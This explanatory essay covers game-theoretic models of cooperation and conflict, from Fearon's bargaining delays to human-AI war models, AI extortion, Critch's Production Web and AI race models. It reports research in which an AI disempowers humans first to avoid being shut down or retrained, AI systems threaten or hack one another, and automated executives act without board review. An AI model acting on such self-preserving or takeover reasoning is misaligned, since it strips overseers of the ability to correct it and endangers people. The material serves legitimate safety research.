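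1. Two states can choose between two deals. Each prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. Both bear a cost for as long as neither gives in.
2. When one gives in, they start a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen deal. A state that cheats profits until the other notices, and from then on both defect.

In his worked example, a state gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers, 0 from the other deal and −5 from having no deal. Both states discount the future at 10 per cent a year, which makes an extra 1 a year for ever worth 10 today. Holding out costs 5 a year compared with giving in, so it pays only if the other state gives in at a rate of at least 0.5 a year. In the equilibrium with the longest delay, each state gives in at exactly that rate. Together they give in at a rate of 1 a year, so the average delay is one year, and 63 per cent of disputes end within a year.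 The general formula is

average delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x and y are the first state's yearly payoffs from the deals it likes more and less, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no deal, and r is the discount rate.

The discount rate also determines whether a deal will last. Let a be what a cheat gets each year until the other state notices, c its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed, z its yearly payoff from keeping the deal, and Δ the time the other state takes to notice. The state keeps the deal if

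rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

The table keeps the numbers from the example and adds the assumption that cheating is worth 20 a year. It applies the condition to the state with the worse deal, which has less to lose by cheating.

| Discount rate | Slowest detection that still deters cheating | Average delay before agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 10 weeks | 99% |
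| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 63% |
| 2% | 11 years | 5 years | 18% |

Patience therefore makes deals easier to keep but harder to reach. Patient states are less tempted to cheat for a quick gain, but they also hold out longer for a better deal, because they care more about its lasting advantage and mind a year's delay less. The usual account of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma includes only the benefit for enforcement.

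The result about delay depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can propose any compromise and know how much each loses by waiting, they typically agree at once, however patient they are. If those losses are private, long delays can return, because a state may hold out to show that it loses little by waiting. Fearon accepts that bargaining theory gives no clear answer here, and he predicts damaging standoffs only in some cases where the future matters a great deal.

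His main historical case is the early Cold War. Both superpowers expected to deal with each other for a long time, so a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma model predicts that they would improve verification and limit their weapons. Yet in 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave the United States "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles thought the arms race was worth its cost because the Soviet Union would have to back down first. This fits the bargaining model well, but one case cannot establish that patience generally prolongs bargaining, and discount rates are hard to measure.

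### Is it harder to agree on a deal or to enforce one?

In an online forum exchange about whether AI systems would cooperate better than people, one participant called bargaining a big obstacle to human cooperation. Another replied that enforcement usually matters more. Large companies lose a great deal to shirking, political infighting and the cost of monitoring, and these losses grow with the company. Universities have no way to enforce an agreement to reward work on the most important problems, so they reward people for publishing papers, which is easy to enforce.

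The defender of bargaining offered other examples: children fighting over a toy, couples arguing about the dishes, and war. But he then suggested that AI systems might avoid war if they could establish who would win. The reply was a numerical example. Suppose both sides know that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9 and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, but, as with the simulated war, nothing would hold A to the result if it lost. A would attack anyway, and B's chance of being conquered would rise to

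0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

B could instead surrender in return for a payment, but once A controlled B, it could take the money back.

Enforcement may not be enough to prevent the war, though. Suppose a court could make A pay, and B's territory is worth $20 trillion to each side. A expects $17 trillion from war and B expects $1 trillion. A would therefore pay up to $3 trillion for a peaceful surrender, and B would accept anything above $1 trillion. They could still go to war if each held out for most of the $2 trillion difference.

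Some historical evidence suggests that bargaining is the main difficulty, and some suggests that enforcement is. Fearon cites studies of trade and monetary talks in which governments worried much more about who would make concessions than about cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations, they made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. But he also warns that states rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so anyone who studies only serious negotiations will underestimate enforcement problems. Enforcement does seem to be the main difficulty with multilateral economic sanctions, because firms and governments often break an embargo after the coalition has agreed on it.

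Arms control shows how one obstacle can hide another. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and the talks were not serious. A 1963 treaty banned atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could easily detect. Satellites later made missile limits verifiable, and the main obstacle then became disagreement over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

If AI systems became much better at enforcing agreements, disputes over terms would probably make up a larger share of the remaining failures, even if bargaining became no harder. Poor enforcement may therefore cause most losses today without being the main problem between systems that can bind themselves to agreements.

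### Two models of war between humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has used both models to analyse a possible war between humans and AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat the war as a Prisoner's Dilemma between humanity and an AI with roughly human-level power and different goals. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

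| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Under current law, a company owns its AI and gains by replacing it with one that serves the company better. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disempower humans first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

This conclusion depends only on the order of the payoffs, but a different order would produce a different game. If attacking alone were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, the game would be a Stag Hunt. If a mutual attack left each side with −1,000, it would be Chicken. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that either game could be the right model. They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest to resolve.

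*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which Goldstein wrote alone, starts from the bargaining range and gives three reasons why the two sides might still go to war:

- Humans and AI may disagree about who would win. Scores on AI tests do not translate into a probability of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently.
- AI may gain power quickly or in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to trust a deal struck today.
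- The two sides may lack focal points, meaning options that stand out so clearly that each expects the other to choose them. Armies can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may have neither.

The models also lead to different predictions and remedies.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Bargaining model |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | Both sides attack | Peace is possible, but uncertainty and shifts in power make war more likely |
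| Effect of measuring AI capabilities better | None, unless it changes the payoffs | Removes one cause of war |
| Main remedies | Let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue | Measure capabilities, limit their growth, give AI territory or other things comparable to what humans have, and include it in democratic politics |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, threatening the AI with legal penalties achieves little, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted is also unreliable. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a transfer from humans to an AI that obeys while humans exploit it. The transfer must exceed 1,000, or the AI would do better to rebel. It must also leave humans with more than 3,000, or they would do better to ignore the AI. If the attacker's payoff is 5,000, a transfer of 1,500 works, but if it is 3,999, no transfer does. Humans might also stop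 honouring the right later.

A peace treaty would fail because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cancer treatment, and billions of these exchanges could make peace worth more than victory. In the payoff table, this would require trade to add more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Mutual attack would remain an equilibrium if the other payoffs stayed the same, so the two sides would still need some confidence in each other.

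The models differ mainly because only the Prisoner's Dilemma assumes a large advantage from attacking first. If each side can get 5,000 by surprising the other, a peaceful division would need 10,000 to satisfy both, but peace yields only 6,000. If neither side can surprise the other, war means a mutual attack that leaves each with 1,000, and both would prefer any division of the 6,000 that gives each of them more than that. Knowing whether an AI or its owner could carry out a decisive surprise attack is therefore more useful for choosing a model than knowing that the two sides' goals conflict.

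The remedies can work against each other too. Trade gives both sides more to lose from war, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* also recommends it. But an AI that earns computing power may become stronger, and the same paper warns that concessions that shift power can make a bargain unstable. Trade is compatible with limits on an AI's growth only if the AI cannot use what it earns to become more powerful. The paper's account of how wars escalate is a Stag Hunt, in which each side prefers to limit its attacks if the other does the same but fears being the only one to do so.

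### Three questions to ask about a conflict

One can identify what prevents cooperation by asking which of three changes would end the problem: an enforceable contract, full information about each party's strength and preferences, or agreement on what would be fair. The table applies this test to examples from this and earlier sections.

| Conflict | Enforceable contract? | Full information? | Agreement on fairness? |
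|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, including a first-strike advantage | Yes | No | No |
| Preventive war against a rising rival | Yes | No | No |
| A cannot tell whether B is strong or weak | No | Yes | No |
| Concert game with unequal payoffs, or the sea wall | No | No | Yes |

Saying that an enforceable contract would prevent a conflict assumes that the parties can agree on its terms. In the preventive war, for instance, A and B could still disagree about how much B should pay. It therefore helps to imagine that a court will enforce any deal and then ask what the parties would still disagree about.

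The answer for Chicken depends on which outcome the drivers are trying to reach. If they agree that a coin toss is a fair way to decide who swerves, they can avoid crashing without a contract, because neither gains by departing from the result. Each then gets −0.5 on average. To get 0 each, both have to swerve, which requires a contract and agreement on its terms.

If all three changes together would not help, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to conflict, perhaps because one is spiteful or their interests are completely opposed.

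A dispute over fair shares can also be a commitment problem. A state may reject a profitable trade deal because its rival would gain more and might later use the extra strength against it. Political scientists call this the relative-gains problem, and Fearon classifies it as a commitment problem because the rival cannot commit to not exploiting its advantage. He found little evidence of this fear in trade disputes between the United States and Europe, where negotiators seemed to want better terms. One way to tell whether a dispute is about shares or commitment is to ask whether the objecting party would accept the same share if its rival could bind itself never to use the gains against it.

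## Which failure could be catastrophic, mutual destruction or neglected public goods?

Either failure could in principle kill everyone. Some researchers consider failed bargaining the greater danger because wars and carried-out threats destroy what the parties already have. They also argue that threats work best when they target whatever the victim cares about most. Others reply that free-riding is just as dangerous when the public good is survival. Neither catastrophe has happened, so both sides argue mostly from human history, laboratory games and simulations.

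### The case that conflict is worse

One can assemble the argument from the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk and its collaborators. It has four premises:

1. Free-riding usually costs the parties a gain they could have made, whereas fighting leaves them with less than they started with.
2. The losses from conflict grow with the parties' power to destroy.
3. Threats target what the victim values most.
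4. Making each AI system do what its developer wants does not prevent any of this.

Bargaining failures and social dilemmas can each destroy something that already existed or only prevent a gain, depending on the game. A bargaining failure is catastrophic only if the disagreement payoff (what each side gets without an agreement) is catastrophic. When A carries out its threat against B, A loses 0.1 and B loses 0.3, and neither gets anything in return, but two friends who go to separate concerts only miss an evening together. Among social dilemmas, if nobody contributes in the five-player public goods game, each player keeps the 10 units they started with and misses out on another 10, whereas fleets that overfish destroy a stock that was there before them.

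The second premise concerns what happens as weapons improve. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges imagines two AI systems in a standoff like the Cold War. He thinks nuclear war might be the best case if they handled it badly, since weapons could be far worse by then. But worse weapons don't necessarily raise the expected loss, because in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, the probability of a crash falls faster than the damage from a crash grows. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why agents would still fight when the stakes are enormous.

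Torges suggests that an AI system could have acquired a commitment to reject unfair offers, either in training that resembled evolution or by imitating people who behave this way. He also considers the objection that rivals could fight a limited war and then go back to negotiating. He replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might make that impossible.

Limited war offers less protection the more often it escalates. Suppose each round of fighting has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a deal and a 10 per cent chance of escalating to total destruction, and otherwise leads to another round. The chance that the war ends in total destruction is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one in six. If the risk of escalation in each round were 1 per cent, that chance would be about one in fifty.

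The third premise follows from what makes a threat profitable. A threat is most profitable when carrying it out would hurt the victim badly and the threatener little. A can extract at most 0.3 by threatening to do 0.3 worth of damage. If A could destroy something that B valued at 2, with the same loss to itself, it could demand up to 2. The best target therefore depends on the victim's values. A threatener has reason to target an agent's computing power if the agent cares about that, or to threaten to cause suffering if the agent cares about the suffering of others.

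This is why researchers who give special weight to preventing extreme suffering worry about threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, and counts deliberately caused suffering among the largest of them. Even a system that isn't cruel might cause suffering because it had committed to doing so if its victim refused its demands. Surrogate goals are meant to make that outcome harmless.

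*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes milder, less speculative forms of extortion. AI surveillance could find secrets for blackmail, and one AI system could hack another to limit its resources. Ransomware would work better if the attacker could bind itself to restore the victim's data after payment. None of these involves the vast suffering of the extreme version, which has no precedent and rests on extending the logic of extortion to much more powerful agents.

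Automated retaliation has a precedent. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. This made the threat of retaliation more believable, but there would have been little chance to stop the system once it was triggered.

### Why alignment may not be enough

Torges calls an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its developer wants, or if it succeeds in doing so. He compares two aligned systems with the American and Soviet governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges thinks that each would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war. An AI system that faithfully served either government would have taken that government's side in the dispute. He notes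 that alignment would be enough to prevent conflict only if the two systems had identical goals and this was common knowledge between them.

Torges's analogy to the Cuban Missile Crisis supports his point less clearly than he suggests, because Kennedy and Khrushchev did reach a deal. He claims that superhuman intelligence would not have guaranteed one. Even superb negotiators could follow different rules of fairness or start from different priors about each other's threats.

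Torges also does not think developers can safely leave this problem to later, more capable systems. Choosing a rule for dividing the gains is itself a bargaining problem, so the systems would need another rule to settle it. He calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He accepts that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to settle the matter by discussion, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

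Torges's evidence that separate development leads to incompatible standards comes from studies of people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Average offers by Western university students usually lay between 42 and 48 per cent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, the averages ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies that paired players from different cultures also found that they cooperated less than players from the same culture. Torges considers this weak evidence, since people may just distrust strangers, and it is even weaker as evidence about software.

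He concludes that developers should act before their systems have to bargain. Developers know less than their successors will about which arrangement would favour them, so they have less reason to fight over the choice. They could give their systems compatible features, such as a shared welfare function or common guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also build one system together, which would avoid conflict between separate systems, but they would still have to agree on how it should weigh their different goals.

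### When the public good is survival

The opposing case starts from a kind of public good that isn't in the five-player game. In a collective-risk dilemma, the members of a group must together contribute enough to avert a disaster. If they fall short, they may all lose whatever they kept for themselves.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested this with groups of six people. Each player started with €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, after seeing what the others gave in the previous round. If the group collected €120, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept what they had not contributed. If it collected less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the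 version of the game.

The table shows what each player would keep on average.

| Risk of losing everything | If everyone gives €20 | If nobody gives anything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

Letting the group fail made financial sense when the risk was 10 per cent. When the risk was 90 per cent, players who shared the cost equally would have kept five times as much as players who gave nothing, yet only about half the groups reached the target. At the lower risks, groups generally failed.

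Not all the groups that failed were selfish. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which is the worst possible result. If every player gave €18, the group would have €108, and each player would have a one-in-ten chance of keeping the remaining €22. That is worth €2.20 on average, less than if they had all given nothing. This weakens the claim that free-riders only miss out on a gain, because people who fail to supply this kind of public good lose, on average, most of what they started with.

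Milinski and colleagues call the game a social dilemma, but like the sea wall it is also a bargaining problem. At 90 per cent risk, if five players are going to give €20 each, the sixth does better to pay the missing €20 than to pay nothing and have a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40. If one treats the ten rounds as a single payment, any division of the €120 in which nobody pays more than €36 is an equilibrium. Each player prefers the divisions in which they pay least.

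Unequal wealth makes it harder to say what a fair division is. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a version of the game in which players started with between €20 and €60. Sharing the cost equally would leave the poorest player with nothing, while having everyone give half their money would mean contributions of €10 to €30. The paper describes the players' actual division of effort as unjust.

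Greater danger does help people cooperate. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models a population in which the more successful strategies spread. Without any risk of collective loss, cooperators died out however many there were at the start. With such a risk, cooperation could last once enough players cooperated, and a higher risk made this easier to achieve. So public goods resemble Chicken in that a worse disaster gives everyone more reason to avoid it. The laboratory experiments show that this reason may not be enough, although the players were people with tens of euros at stake, not governments or AI systems.

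### Extinction without a war

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, describes how competition between companies could kill everyone without any fighting. The main version of his "Production Web" story runs as follows:

1. Companies adopt software that automates their management. Those that do not adopt it fall behind.
2. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with each other. Eventually they can operate without human workers or outside suppliers.
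3. They stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose track of what they do. They sell people plentiful cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they cause harm.
4. Their production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not. By then, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them, and the companies' facilities are too well defended.

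Critch changes the details of his scenario to show that they matter little. Software might replace engineers before managers. Governments might demand detailed reports, but some countries might then relax their rules to attract business. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure remains. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there whoever is in front. Fixing or closing one company would not stop it.

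In the fastest version, factories that build more factories begin to cover the Earth in the second year. The three automated organisations that run them agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid conflict. Their bargaining succeeds, but people still die out. Preventing war between AI systems would therefore not be enough to protect people who have no say in the agreement.

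Critch presents these as stories. The early steps resemble things companies already do, but the later ones have no comparable support.

### Would aligned systems help their owners to stop?

In the discussion of the post, critics objected that the companies' AI systems are simply misaligned. An AI that served its company's shareholders would not pursue production for its own sake. It would tell the board what was happening, and if oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had worked to build factories. Aligned systems could also help their owners negotiate with rivals and design more cooperative systems. The critics thought the disasters in these stories would basically not occur if developers could align each system with its owner.

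Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition erodes it. In his example, a board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check decisions. The meetings slow the company, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI does as instructed, and the company moves further from what people want. This is a social dilemma, and Critch agreed that it would also be a failure to bargain, because all the boards would like everyone to slow down but fail to agree on a way to do it.

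Part of the disagreement is about how much slower a company grows if it goes on serving people. Suppose one group of companies reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. If a rival group diverts 1 per cent of its investment to keeping people alive, it grows by 9.9 per cent, and after 50 years the first group is only about 5 per cent larger. If human oversight halves the rival's growth to 5 per cent, the first group ends up about ten times larger. The critics had in mind the cost of supporting people, which Critch agreed is tiny in the long run. He was more worried about the early advantage companies would gain by ignoring human values.

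His critics thought that this kind of competition would do most of its damage through wars or a scramble for resources in space that nobody securely owned. If they are right, the erosion of public goods would become catastrophic through a bargaining failure.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons not to rely on aligned AI assistants to help design cooperative systems, though it accepts that people with such assistants would be better placed to do this than people today. Alignment may fail early, or developers may build very capable systems without first building helpful assistants. Even if early systems are aligned, they will have to bargain over the design of their successors, so their developers need to understand bargaining well enough to avoid building in habits that make it fail.

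### Comparing the two dangers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* counts wars, extortion and ruined public goods all as conflict. Its other two categories of failure are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they should not, for example by fixing prices.

It also lists seven factors that can cause these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (when a group of agents develops goals or abilities that no member has), and security weaknesses. Most of them could contribute to either danger. Secrets can lead to war, for instance, and selection pressures on companies drive Critch's story. A later assessment, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems*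 (2026), separates failures in how agents interact from failures in how people govern them. Critch's story depends on both, since the companies compete and the regulators fall behind.

Experiments with AI systems do not show which failure is more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. In a simulation from the same year, language models controlled eight countries. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. These models are now old, and they had nothing real at stake. The only historical case study of conflict in the 2025 report is Dead Hand, which predates modern AI and never launched a missile.

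Human history does not settle the question either. People have ruined many shared resources and fought many wars, but the number of small failures is weak evidence of how likely extinction is. AI systems might also make war less likely. The same report notes that sufficiently reliable systems could weigh more information than human commanders and judge their own uncertainty better.

War could come much faster. Critch imagines two countries that use AI to watch each other's arsenals and have promised to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge changes little if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. In 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it.

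Financial markets show how fast automated systems can fail and how people can interrupt them. In May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to later studies, trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Exchanges could temporarily halt trading for everybody, but no authority can impose a pause on two hostile armies.

A slower disaster gives people more time to notice and change course. A fishery can recover if the fleets stop in time, and Milinski's groups often needed only a few more euros to reach their target. But a slow decline can be hard to oppose while it brings benefits. In Critch's stories, cheap goods and free houses keep most people content until it is too late. Limited wars are partly reversible if both sides survive to rebuild. But nobody can undo the result once a group has crossed the threshold for disaster in a collective-risk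 dilemma, or once a system like Dead Hand has fired.

The number of parties affects the risks of mutual destruction and neglected public goods differently. In the public goods game, a player gets back 0.4 of each unit they contribute in a group of five but only 0.04 in a group of fifty, so larger groups make free-riding more tempting. Communication may offset some of that temptation. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, even if the groups were culturally mixed. Communication did not change the behaviour of committed free-riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group fell behind.

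The threshold for providing a public good can sometimes be met despite a few free-riders, but a war needs only two parties, so a small risk in each relationship can add up to a large one. Ten powerful AI systems, for example, form 45 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic war, the chance of at least one such war would be about 36 per cent. This is a simplification, because real disputes are not independent. Systems form alliances and learn from each other's crises.

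The two dangers differ most in scale for people who think some outcomes are worse than extinction. Either war or a collective failure to protect air and water could kill everyone. But a threat may involve suffering because the victim cares about preventing it, whereas nobody depletes a resource to make others suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that its focus on conflict is easier to justify for those who give special weight to reducing suffering. Someone who regards extinction as the worst outcome has less reason to put conflict first, and would need to know which failure is more likely to cause extinction.

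## Is the race to build advanced AI a commons problem?

A company that skips a safety test on a new AI system gets to market sooner and keeps the profit, while everyone bears the extra risk of an accident. If nothing else were at stake, the race would be a commons problem like overfishing, and a rule that bound every developer would solve it. The commons model fits the 2026 calls for a slowdown fairly well where they concern American companies. Between the United States and China, it also matters who would be ahead when the slowdown ended, and the model leaves that out.

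Suppose skipping the test earns a company 10 and adds an expected loss of 100 to the world, of which the company bears 5. The company gains 5 overall and everyone else loses 95. The comparison with fishing is imperfect, though, because fleets share the loss of future catches, whereas an AI that killed everyone would kill its developers too. A developer that believed in this danger would have a strong reason of its own to be careful.

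That reason is weaker if somebody else will build the system anyway. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control of its own AI, even if China keeps control. The United States therefore goes ahead. China could reason the same way, even if both countries would prefer that nobody built one.

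Models of AI races differ on who bears the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety work faster and more cheaply but may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains. Because they alone bear this risk, the model does not describe a commons problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research creates a risk of disaster that all the firms share.

### How rivalry erodes safety

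The best-known model is that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from the range 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
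- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and cutting corners gains a team little. How much safety the teams choose in equilibrium also depends on what they know:

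1. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same s. Lowering s by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.
2. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams take more risks.
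3. If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ. This is not worth doing if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, with e = 1 and µ = 2. The more capable team wins in every case, but the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. If neither knows any capability, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6, and the risk is 20 per cent. If both know everything, the more capable team sees that it leads by 0.4, so it cuts its safety level to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 per cent.

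Knowing the second team's capability can also make a leader more cautious. If that capability were only 0.2, a leader that knew this would take full precautions, whereas one that knew only its own capability would still run a 20 per cent risk. The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, with µ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
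|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. In their model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when µ and e are both low, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. They recommend lowering enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and encouraging teams to merge. Merging every team would be a large task, since a 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries.

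The model resembles a fishery only when e is between 0 and 1, where each team's risk-taking harms the others. At e = 1, the losing team gets nothing whether the winner's AI succeeds or causes a disaster, so the winner's recklessness harms people outside the race but not its rival. At e = 0, no team has a reason to hurry. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a promise by developers to share part of any enormous profits. If the losers benefited from the promise, it would have much the same effect as lowering e.

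*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players who lagged behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, which supports one of the model's predictions. Players also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round, which teams in the 2013 model cannot do because they choose only once.

More recent theory adds some of what the 2013 model leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to each other's progress, but they can observe a rival's internal systems only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. Such a delay makes an agreement to slow down harder to enforce, as in Fearon's model of treaties. The paper also cites a 2024 model, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, of how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

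### One race, three games

Whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken depends largely on how dangerous it is. Suppose two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5 from slower development. If one wins the race safely, it gets 10 and the loser gets 0, but both get −10 if there is a disaster. The chance of disaster is d if only one state races and D if both do. A lone racer expects 10(1 − d) − 10d, and its rival expects −10d. If both race, each is equally likely to win and expects 5(1 − D) − 10D.

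| Chance of disaster with one racer (d) | With two racers (D) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 5 | 8 | −1 | 2 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 30% | 40% | 5 | 4 | −3 | −1 | Stag Hunt |
| 10% | 60% | 5 | 8 | −1 | −4 | Chicken |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only an agreement with penalties helps. In the Stag Hunt, a state prefers to hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too, so reliable inspections could be enough. In Chicken, a state most wants to race alone, but it would rather let its rival win than have both race. It may therefore start early and publicly to make the other give up. In the mixed equilibrium, each state races half the time, and both race a quarter of the time.

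Two governments can also disagree about the risks and so believe they are in different games. If one thinks the first row is right and the other thinks the second is, inspections will only confirm the more worried government's fear that its rival is racing.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the Prisoner's Dilemma model of the race, which it attributes to people who favour racing. It argues that they overestimate the gains, that speed increases several kinds of risk, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

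Katzke and Futerman make the fullest case for the Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from what advocates of a race assume, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a state that races faces three dangers even if it is winning:

- Rivals may attack its data centres and chip factories before it finishes, because they expect to be at its mercy afterwards.
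- It may lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat the armies of great powers. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- The few people who control the system would have the same advantage over their own country, which could end its democracy.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. (The printed table matches their description only if one reads the second player's payoff first.) If q is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is better when 10q > 2q + (1 − q). This simplifies to q > 1/9, so a state would need very little trust in its rival to justify holding back.

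The threshold is this low partly because a state that holds back alone loses so little. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone were worth −50 instead of 0, with the other payoffs unchanged, a state would have to be 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. But the danger of disaster should also lower the payoff from a mutual race, which would bring the threshold down again. The case for a Stag Hunt is plausible, but cooperation would not necessarily be easy.

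### What a slowdown has to settle

Even the simplest race gives the leader and the follower something to bargain over. In the example with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, the leader gets 0.4 and the follower 0 when both know everything. If both agreed to take full precautions, the leader would still win and get 1. The agreement creates a gain of 0.6, all of which goes to the leader unless it shares some with the follower in return for its cooperation. The follower could demand most of the 0.6, since its readiness to race forces the leader to cut corners.

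Real slowdowns raise the same problem, but measured in time. Suppose one company is six months ahead. If both stop work for a year, the leader keeps its lead. If they instead agree not to go beyond the leader's current level for a year, the follower catches up after six months. Both rules treat the companies alike on paper, and each company has a reason to call the rule it prefers the fair one.

The parties also have to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. According to Vaynman and Volpe, control is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not yet part of everyday economic and military life. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions,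 because it would need exceptionally large data centres that a state could keep apart from its other military computing. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power.

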